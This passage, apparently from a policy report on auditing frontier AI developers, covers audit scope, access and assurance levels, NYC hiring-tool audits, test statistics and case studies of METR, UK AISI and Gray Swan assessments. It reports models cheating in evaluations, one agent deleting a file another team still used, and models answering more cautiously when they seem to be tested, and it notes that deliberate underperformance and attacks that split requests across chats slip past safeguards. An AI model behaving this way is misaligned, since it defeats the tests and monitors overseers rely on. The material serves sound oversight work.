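Even a good framework wouldn't settle whether to release a model. Suppose the framework requires a week of attacks by skilled testers, and none succeeds. Then, two days before launch, an outside researcher publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards on most similar models. The developer has followed a sensible rule, but it shouldn't release the model yet. Conversely, a developer that files a test report late has broken its framework, though the model may be harmless. A model with weak safeguards might also be safe enough to release to a few vetted security firms.

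Release also requires deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, and auditors have no special authority to make that judgement. For example, a model that can break into networks can also help companies find their own weaknesses before criminals do. An auditor can estimate the risk and say how uncertain the estimate is, but somebody else has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

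Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Under such a rule, a model that was too dangerous could become acceptable because a rival launched something similar, and an auditor could truthfully report compliance both before and after the rival's launch.

Compliance reviews are still useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems that they haven't told their managers. The Illinois audits will mostly be compliance reviews. A good result will be evidence that the developer keeps its promises, but readers will need to read the promises themselves to judge whether they are adequate.

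### The claim, the criteria and the object

A claim has to be specific enough that an auditor could find it to be false. For example, an auditor can check "the version that customers will use refused at least 95% of the requests in our test set", but not "we take cyber risk seriously". Brundage and colleagues cite vague claims as one reason outside assessors of frontier AI have so far confirmed few specific statements by developers.

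The criteria define what counts as a pass. Because frontier AI has no settled standards, the auditor usually has to assemble the criteria from the developer's framework, the law and industry practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees the results, as many scientists do. Otherwise the developer and auditor may choose a pass mark that the model happens to meet.

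The object is harder to choose than it looks. An auditor could examine one model, a product built on it, or the whole company, and a sound finding about the first can mislead people about the last. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, which would affect the hacking model as follows:

- The developer runs many versions. The auditor tests the public one, while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
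- The settings around the model change. The developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, and it becomes more dangerous although the model itself is the same.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. The model refuses to plan a break-in when somebody asks outright, but an attacker splits the job into innocent-looking pieces across several chats.
- The product is secure and the company isn't. A thief who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it with no safeguards at all.

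For these reasons they want auditors to treat the whole company as the main object of study, even when an audit covers only one part in detail. This approach costs more and requires more kinds of expertise. A narrower audit is still useful if the auditor reports what they assumed about the rest of the company.

An audit can also examine results, such as test scores, or the process that produced them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue for examining both, because each gives only partial evidence. A model can score well on a test that was too easy, and a company with tidy procedures can still build a bad system. They tried their method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging but preliminary, and the researchers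 don't claim to have shown that better procedures cause better outcomes.

Kim and colleagues would also have the auditor speak to users and to the people the system affects, as well as to engineers. For a hiring tool, that means recruiters and applicants. (They call this broad exercise "assurance" and keep "audit" for checks on results alone, so two reports with the same word on the cover may cover very different ground.)

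### The period and the events that reopen the audit

Developers often change their systems, so an accurate finding may be wrong a month later. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and automatically monitor the live product's behaviour. The auditor would specify the model version, safeguards and form of release on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse if any of these changed materially.

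The field hasn't agreed on which changes to a system are material enough to reopen an audit. If every small update reopened it, a developer might put off fixing a safeguard to avoid the paperwork. If only a new model reopened it, the developer could give the existing model control of a web browser and keep its favourable report. A workable compromise is for the scope to list the specific events that reopen the audit, which leaves the developer and auditor less to argue about later.

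The scope also needs a rule for changing it, because an auditor may find halfway through that the real problem is somewhere nobody had thought to look. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to follow such leads, and that the final report should list what they left out and why, including any access the developer refused.

### Access, and how to protect secrets

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. An auditor may be able to find a flaw in a product's safeguards through queries alone, but can't determine who approved the release that way.

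| Access | What it can reveal | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | How the model and its safeguards respond to a user | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| A version with few or no safeguards | The model's underlying abilities, without refusals getting in the way | Whether the released safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning and output probabilities | Abilities and risks that its final answers don't show | Whether the company uses other, riskier versions |
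| Weights and internal activity, or permission to train the model further | Deliberate underperformance in tests, and how easily extra training brings out dangerous abilities | How the company makes decisions |
| Test logs and computing records | Whether the developer ran its tests as described, and signs of undisclosed training runs | Whether the tests measured the right thing |
| Internal documents | The rules, past incidents, and who approved what | Whether staff follow the rules |
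| Staff interviews | How decisions really get made, and any pressure to approve a launch | Technical facts that the staff themselves don't know |

People in the field call query access "black-box", a partial view of the model's workings "grey-box", and full access to the weights and internal activity "white-box". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. A few received models before release, but rarely by more than a few weeks.

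Homewood and colleagues instead sort a company's information by how close it is to the actual work. A minimal compliance review would use only sources that describe how the company intends to govern itself, such as published policies and organisation charts. A reviewer could use these to confirm that the company has a safety committee, but not that the committee has ever delayed anything. A comprehensive review would add internal reports, interviews and technical systems.

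Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor's laptop with notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would be well worth stealing. The usual protections come from other industries:

- Auditors read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room, or on a company device that records what they open.
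- The audit firm divides the work so that no one person sees everything.
- Auditors sign confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaking them.
- The auditor runs tests on the weights inside a secure computing environment and takes away only the results.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's tests without consent. A secure environment can protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

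A developer may still refuse a request. Brundage and colleagues say that if it gives no adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion about the missing evidence, as financial auditors can. This rule gives the developer a reason to negotiate access before the audit starts.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

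| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | "We found no evidence of this ability in our tests" | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
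| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; sample logs; detailed safety documents; interviews across teams | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
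| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections | The developer complied, even on the assumption that it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected that, with enough investment, AAL-2 would become practical in the first half of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly late that year. One of the first examples of AAL-1 was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

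Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.05%. Time is likely to be the bigger obstacle, because several months is a long delay in an industry that releases models often.

An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean that the developer is good. It also doesn't change which question the audit answers.

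The levels also combine how deeply the auditor looked with how much of the company the audit covered, which a reader might want to know separately. If an auditor spent a year with the weights of a single model to check a single claim, the audit wouldn't fit neatly into any level, and its report would have to describe the depth and breadth in words.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has published an account of the role of outside assessors. The account covers tests of models and safeguards, but not wider auditing or regulatory compliance, and lists three functions for assessors.

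One is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's work. The assessor might rerun a test, ask whether it measures the right thing, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. For the hacking model, this could mean asking whether "capture the flag" exercises, a kind of hacking contest, test real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. The next is robustness, in which assessors use their own methods, including trying to break the safeguards. The last is supplementation, in which outside experts provide skills the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

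Supplementation is useful, but it isn't auditing, because the specialist helps produce the work an auditor would check. A developer that lists all its outside helpers together may therefore seem to have had more independent scrutiny than it did.

The Forum says outside assessment can complement internal safety work but doesn't replace it, and Brundage and colleagues would accept that. They differ more on how much access assessors should have. The Forum wants them to receive "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to test the company's claims about itself.

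An auditor needs only information that bears on the audit, so disagreements over access are mainly about what the auditor is trying to find out and who decides what is necessary. An auditor checking that a product refuses harmful requests may need little beyond the product, but one checking that the company isn't using a riskier version internally needs records of internal deployment. If the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can narrow a broad audit even though the stated claim stays the same. It would be better to agree on the claim first and then let the auditor decide what evidence it needs.

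### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, a New York City law in force since July 2023, shows how much can go wrong in setting an audit's scope. Employers must commission a yearly independent "bias audit" of certain automated hiring tools, post a summary online and notify applicants. The auditor groups candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

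The first problem is that employers decide whether the law covers them. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers who followed up found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fourteen of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City had posted an audit. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit might have no tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count. They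 call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but the researchers couldn't prove that they were.

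*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, since each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The paper's findings about the data behind the ratios are more worrying.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. The effect can be large. If *s* of *n* women advance, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from

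*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the example above, 25 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate between 0.32 and 0.52. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8 under the worst assumption about who is missing. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

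The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer's posted audit may include little or no data on its own hiring. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use "test data", and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. About 86% of the audits gave no date for the tool's first use. Many also lacked a version number, so a reader comparing audits from different years couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

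Enforcement did little to make up for the weak rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. According to DLA Piper, the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

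### A scope for the hacking model

Suppose the developer of the hacking model sends its auditor a draft scope, and the auditor sends back a corrected one-page version.

| Item | Developer's draft | Auditor's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The model's safeguards meet our safety framework | (a) The developer followed its framework for this model. (b) The framework is adequate for the risk of serious cyberattacks. (c) The safeguards on the release version withstand 500 hours of attack by skilled testers |
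| Criteria | The safeguards block 95% of requests in the developer's test set | For (a), the framework. For (b), the law and the best current industry practice. For (c), pass marks that the auditor fixes before testing |
| Object | The public chat product | Every version in use, including internal and partner versions; account monitoring; protection of the weights; the release decision |
| Period | The five days of testing | From the start of training to release, then 90 days of monitoring |
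| Access | Queries to the public product | Queries to the release version and to one without safeguards; partial view of the model's workings; test logs; records of computing use and internal deployment; incident reports; interviews with staff whom the auditor selects |
| Secrets | The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement | The same, and the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer may not view or train on the auditor's tests |
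| Assurance level | Not stated | AAL-2 |
| Exclusions | Not stated | Biological risks, because a separate team is examining them; hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud, which an AAL-2 audit can't rule out |
| Reopening events | None | A new version; a new tool or wider permissions; a weaker filter; release to a new group of users; a published attack that works; a serious incident or suspected theft |
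| Changes to the scope | Only with the developer's consent | The auditor may follow new leads, and will report any refusal of access |

Under the first draft, the developer could pass the audit even if its own engineers used a version with no safeguards and the weights were stored on a poorly protected server. It could also give the model new tools the day after the audit and keep advertising the result. The developer would have decided for itself which of its systems to submit for audit, as a New York employer does.

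The corrected scope separates compliance, adequacy and the strength of the safeguards, so a good finding on one can't hide a bad finding on another. It doesn't cover whether the developer should release the model. The 500-hour figure is a judgement.

The correction also makes the audit much longer. If the launch is three weeks away, the auditor can't finish in time, and the developer has to choose between delaying the launch and accepting a smaller audit. A reasonable smaller audit, at AAL-1, would test the release version's safeguards and check the main steps of the framework. Its report would state on the first page that the auditor did not examine internal versions, the security of the weights or the adequacy of the framework.

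## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

An audit starts with a plan and ends some months after the report, when somebody checks whether the developer has fixed the problems. Suppose the developer of the hacking model has accepted the auditor's broader scope. The auditor now has to find out whether the developer followed its safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the safeguards withstand skilled attackers.

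### Gathering evidence inside the company

When planning the audit, the auditor writes down what evidence would disprove each claim, then assigns people and time to look for it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise the work of the missing roles goes unaudited. Few audit firms could meet that standard today without subcontractors. A common planning mistake is to work backwards from the launch date. The signs are planned tests that nobody ran and interviews crammed into the last few days.

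The auditor then collects documents, and should ask for raw test logs as well as the summaries that managers read. A developer can hide a problem by handing over too much. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A developer can also tidy up its files afterwards. An auditor should be suspicious if a risk assessment has a later creation date than the release it supposedly informed, if nobody objected to anything in writing, or if a figure in the summary can't be reproduced from the logs.

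For interviews, Kim and colleagues provide a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, along with separate questions for each group, from company leaders to the people the system affects. An auditor can use these to find tasks that no team is doing. If the security and product teams each say that the other watches for suspicious accounts, probably nobody does. Interviews go wrong when the developer picks the interviewees or a manager sits in. The answers then tend to sound alike, and nobody can remember a safety concern that delayed a launch.

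Next, the auditor traces a sample of past release decisions from the first risk assessment to the version that customers received. The sample should come from engineering records of what went live, because the auditor wants to find any release that bypassed the safety team, and a list from that team would leave those out.

A small sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose the developer made 40 releases and updates in a year and skipped a required check on four of them. An auditor who picks eight at random has a 39% chance of missing all four. With a sample of 20, the chance falls to about 5%.

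### Repeating old tests and running new ones

The auditor reruns some of the developer's tests to check the reported results. It must first confirm that it is testing the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools. A different result may have an innocent explanation, such as a longer time limit. But if the logs show that the developer ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring run, the developer was reporting selectively.

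New tests are meant to find problems that the developer missed. They lose their value if the questions leak into training data, so Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the tests.

Models can also cheat. The hacking model might find the answer on the test machine instead of breaking into the simulated network, so its score would overstate its skill. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

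A score alone doesn't reveal cheating, so somebody has to check the transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, used an automated tool to search old test transcripts and had people confirm each case of successful cheating the tool reported. NIST warns that the tool may still have missed some cases.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose the auditor gives the model 300 tasks and it does nothing harmful in any of them. If each run has the same probability *p* of a failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

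(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 300 runs the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't establish that.

On a service that handles 5 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 50,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need 15 million clean runs. In UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a typical run of the newest model cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 15 million would cost about $2.5 billion. Short chat tests are far cheaper, but no auditor could afford to rule out rare failures in long tasks this way.

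The bound is also too low if the runs aren't independent. An auditor might get 300 runs by testing 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, the sample size is effectively 30, and the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%.

It takes much less testing to show that a model *can* do something, so a dozen runs may be enough to establish that it is dangerous, even though thousands may not be enough to establish that it is safe. If a model succeeds in all of 12 independent runs, the same reasoning gives 95% confidence that its success rate on that test is at least 78%.

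### Why real use may be worse than the tests

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. They may not, for example, if the tester didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. A criminal with more patience, better tools or a larger computing budget may get further. To help readers judge this, UK AISI plots how far models get through a 32-step simulated attack as they process more text, up to 100 million tokens. If a model is still making progress when the budget runs out, the result understates its ability.

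The test tasks may also be unrepresentative. Real users write in more languages, hold longer conversations and connect the model to tools that the auditor never considered. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI has noted that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts that a model would face at a well-protected company, so a model that succeeds on them may not succeed against a real company.

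Some models show signs of recognising a test. The non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but it is no longer visible in newer ones. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

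A model that behaves better when a task looks like a test undermines the audit's statistics more than a small sample does. Another 10,000 clean runs will tighten the bound on its behaviour in tests but provide little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. An auditor can make test tasks more realistic and compare the results with a sample of real use, and should rely on the sample if the two differ.

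Finally, the developer may update the model. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 18% of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved an industrial control test that no earlier model had passed. Both versions had the same product name, but an auditor who had examined only the earlier one would have understated the risk.

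### Drafting and grading the conclusion

Before finishing the report, the auditor shows its findings to the developer, which may know of a factual error or a missing document. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it asked follow-up questions about Anthropic's drafts and obtained further private evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

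That exchange improved the evidence, but the same process also lets a developer bargain over the wording. If a "serious weakness" in the draft becomes an "opportunity for improvement" in the final version, and no new evidence explains the change, the auditor has probably given in. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the developer's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what the developer disputed.

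The written conclusion should answer each claim in the scope separately and state its assurance level. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a model for grading the answers. Under the Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) points out that the EU imposed this duty even though the technology was sensitive and the assessors were new to the work. The paper uses this precedent to argue for compulsory outside assessment of general-purpose AI, with an exemption if a developer can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks.

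Under the Act, the auditor grades compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", then gives an overall opinion on the same scale. If it can't reach a conclusion on a point, it must explain why. For any opinion other than "positive", it must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

The overall grade is of limited use because one negative finding makes it negative. A platform that breaks one rule about its terms and conditions gets the same overall grade as a platform that breaks most of its obligations, so readers have to look at the individual grades. An AI audit with one overall grade would have the same problem, since poor record-keeping and stolen model weights could both produce a "negative".

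A good audit grade doesn't bind the regulator. The European Commission investigates platforms separately, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for the misleading design of its paid verification badge.

### Publication and follow-up

Platforms must publish their audit reports within three months of receiving them. They may remove confidential information or details that would create a security risk, but they must give the Commission and the national regulator the full version and the reasons for each removal, so officials can check whether a platform has used a claim of secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding. Illinois, by contrast, gives officials no explicit right to see the unredacted audit of an AI developer.

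The rules for voluntary audits are still being negotiated. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators inside the company should be free to publish. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

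Outsiders can't tell from blacked-out text whether the redactions are justified, but an auditor who has read the original can help. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 it again reviewed an unredacted report and described the redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work. Readers should be wary of a report that omits these details or redacts the conclusion along with the evidence.

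The last step is to check whether the developer has acted on the audit. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations with a plan, and must justify any it rejects. AI developers have no comparable general duty.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public responses by companies to outside findings about their frontier models. It collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

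Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the real response rate is probably higher than 14%, but outsiders can't verify unannounced fixes. A follow-up audit could check for them with fairly little work by rerunning the tests the system failed. It should also include variations on those tests, because a developer may have blocked the exact attack in the report and left similar ones open.

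### Three outside assessments

Three assessments from 2026 show how much of this procedure outsiders already carry out. They are METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026); UK AISI's hacking test Zero Energy, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026); and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results from the security startup Gray Swan.

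| Assessment | Access | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A private supplement to Anthropic's report, correspondence with staff and material from an earlier review | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Checked whether the evidence supported the main claims in one section |
| UK AISI | A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with cyber safeguards off | 10 to 13 November 2026, after five months building the test | Had the model attack a simulated company network 12 times |
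| Gray Swan | The models' behaviour on its own private test tasks | Continuing, as developers release models | Ran models on up to 17 sets of tests and published the scores |

**METR's review.** Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met this threshold.

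METR had access to private material and found several weaknesses. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring. Five people had initially given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

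METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of such automation. An auditor working before the launch wouldn't have had the evidence from public use. METR also graded the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim, so it could say that Anthropic had reached the right answer on inadequate evidence.

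This was the closest of the three to an audit, but it covered only one section of one report. METR didn't run new tests for the review or examine Anthropic's wider practices, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have known about the review even after a veto, though not its findings. METR says it wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

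UK AISI built the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps to test whether a model could break into a well-designed system with no planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. UK AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", so the test helped verify one of the company's claims.

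Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The abstract of UK AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. The published test therefore doesn't show whether a criminal could get the same help from the public version. An audit would have tested those safeguards and examined the security of the model's weights and how OpenAI decided to release the model. UK AISI published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so customers couldn't consider it beforehand.

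Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker makes it easy to compare developers. One set of tests measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a model that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

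A gap that wide is clearly meaningful. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, may not be, because 25 scenarios can't represent everything that people ask agents to do. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but also harder for outsiders to check whether the tasks are fair. The tracker scores models and doesn't audit companies, so it can't show whether a developer followed its own framework or runs a riskier version internally. Gray Swan also sells AI security products, and a full audit report would list any developers among its customers.

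### Whether auditors can keep pace

Some critics doubt that auditors can keep up with AI development, and these cases give them some support. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. When METR published its review of the February risk report in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover. Developers' own reports also lag. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered only the period up to 15 July.

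The objection is strongest for tests of what a model can do, since a new model can quickly make them obsolete. Findings about things that change more slowly, such as a company's release procedure, may still be useful a year later. METR's criticisms of the staff survey also apply to any later survey with the same design, whichever model it concerns.

Continuous monitoring is the main alternative to periodic audits for the parts that change quickly. Auditors would receive automatic alerts when a developer changed a model, loosened a filter or began an unusually large training run, and would regularly check samples of real use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker of each company's recent audit conclusions, which an oversight body would update after material changes. Customers would then know when they could no longer rely on an old report.

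Monitoring after release can find failures so rare that a test before release would probably miss them. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of revealing this. On a service with 5 million tasks a day, the failure would happen about 50 times a day. If a monitor checks a random 1% of tasks and recognises the failure whenever it sees it, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one case within a week.

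By then, however, the service will have produced about 350 failures. That may be acceptable if the failure is a deleted file, but not if it is help with a biological weapon. Krywko quotes Steinhardt as saying that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Monitoring also raises privacy problems because the samples contain customers' work. It misses any system the developer hasn't connected to it.

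Auditors can do some of the monitoring from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team like this can ask about a training run while it is under way instead of reading about it months later. But the team may become as deferential as the examiners who work inside large US banks, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

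A sensible arrangement would use monitoring to determine when to retest and a separate team to run the tests. For example, if the developer of the hacking model gave it a new tool, the monitor would alert the auditor, and a team working outside the developer's offices would repeat the tests that the tool might affect. This would take days instead of months, and most of the earlier audit would still stand. The audit contract should specify who can restrict the model during the retests, because if only the developer can act on an alert, it may be reluctant to do so during a profitable launch.

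## Giving advance notice of a deployment

An auditor may spend months at a developer without the regulator knowing that a new model exists or when it will go on sale. Lawmakers who require advance notice have to decide what triggers it, who receives it, how early it is due, what it must contain and what happens if the developer's plans change.

The event that triggers the duty to notify matters most because it determines what the regulator learns. Some rules require developers to notify the regulator that a model exists or soon will. This notice can arrive months before release, but it may not include a launch date. Other rules require developers to give notice when a model is about to reach users. The regulator then knows when to act, but the developer may already have used the model internally for weeks.

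### Notice that a model exists

The EU AI Act requires developers to report that certain models exist. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that it will.

A large model passes 10^25 operations early in training. Suppose the developer of the hacking model trains it for 90 days at a steady rate, using 3 × 10^26 operations in total. It passes 10^25 after one thirtieth of the run, on day 3, so the notice is due by day 17 at the latest. In practice, the developer knows the total when it plans the run, so the two weeks may begin before training does.

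The notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. It does not have to include a launch date, test results or a description of safeguards. The developer can also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk once it finds out. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

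In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a more explicit rule on notice before training. Developers would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The proposal was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department never put the rule into force.

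Notice given before training can describe the planned computing power, the abilities the developer expects, and how the developer will protect the weights from theft, but it can't include test results because there is no model to test yet. A regulator could use the notice to recruit testers or build a new test, which is useful when a test like Zero Energy takes five months to build. But some planned training runs fail or change, so a regulator that prepared for every one would waste some of its work.

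### The EU's model report

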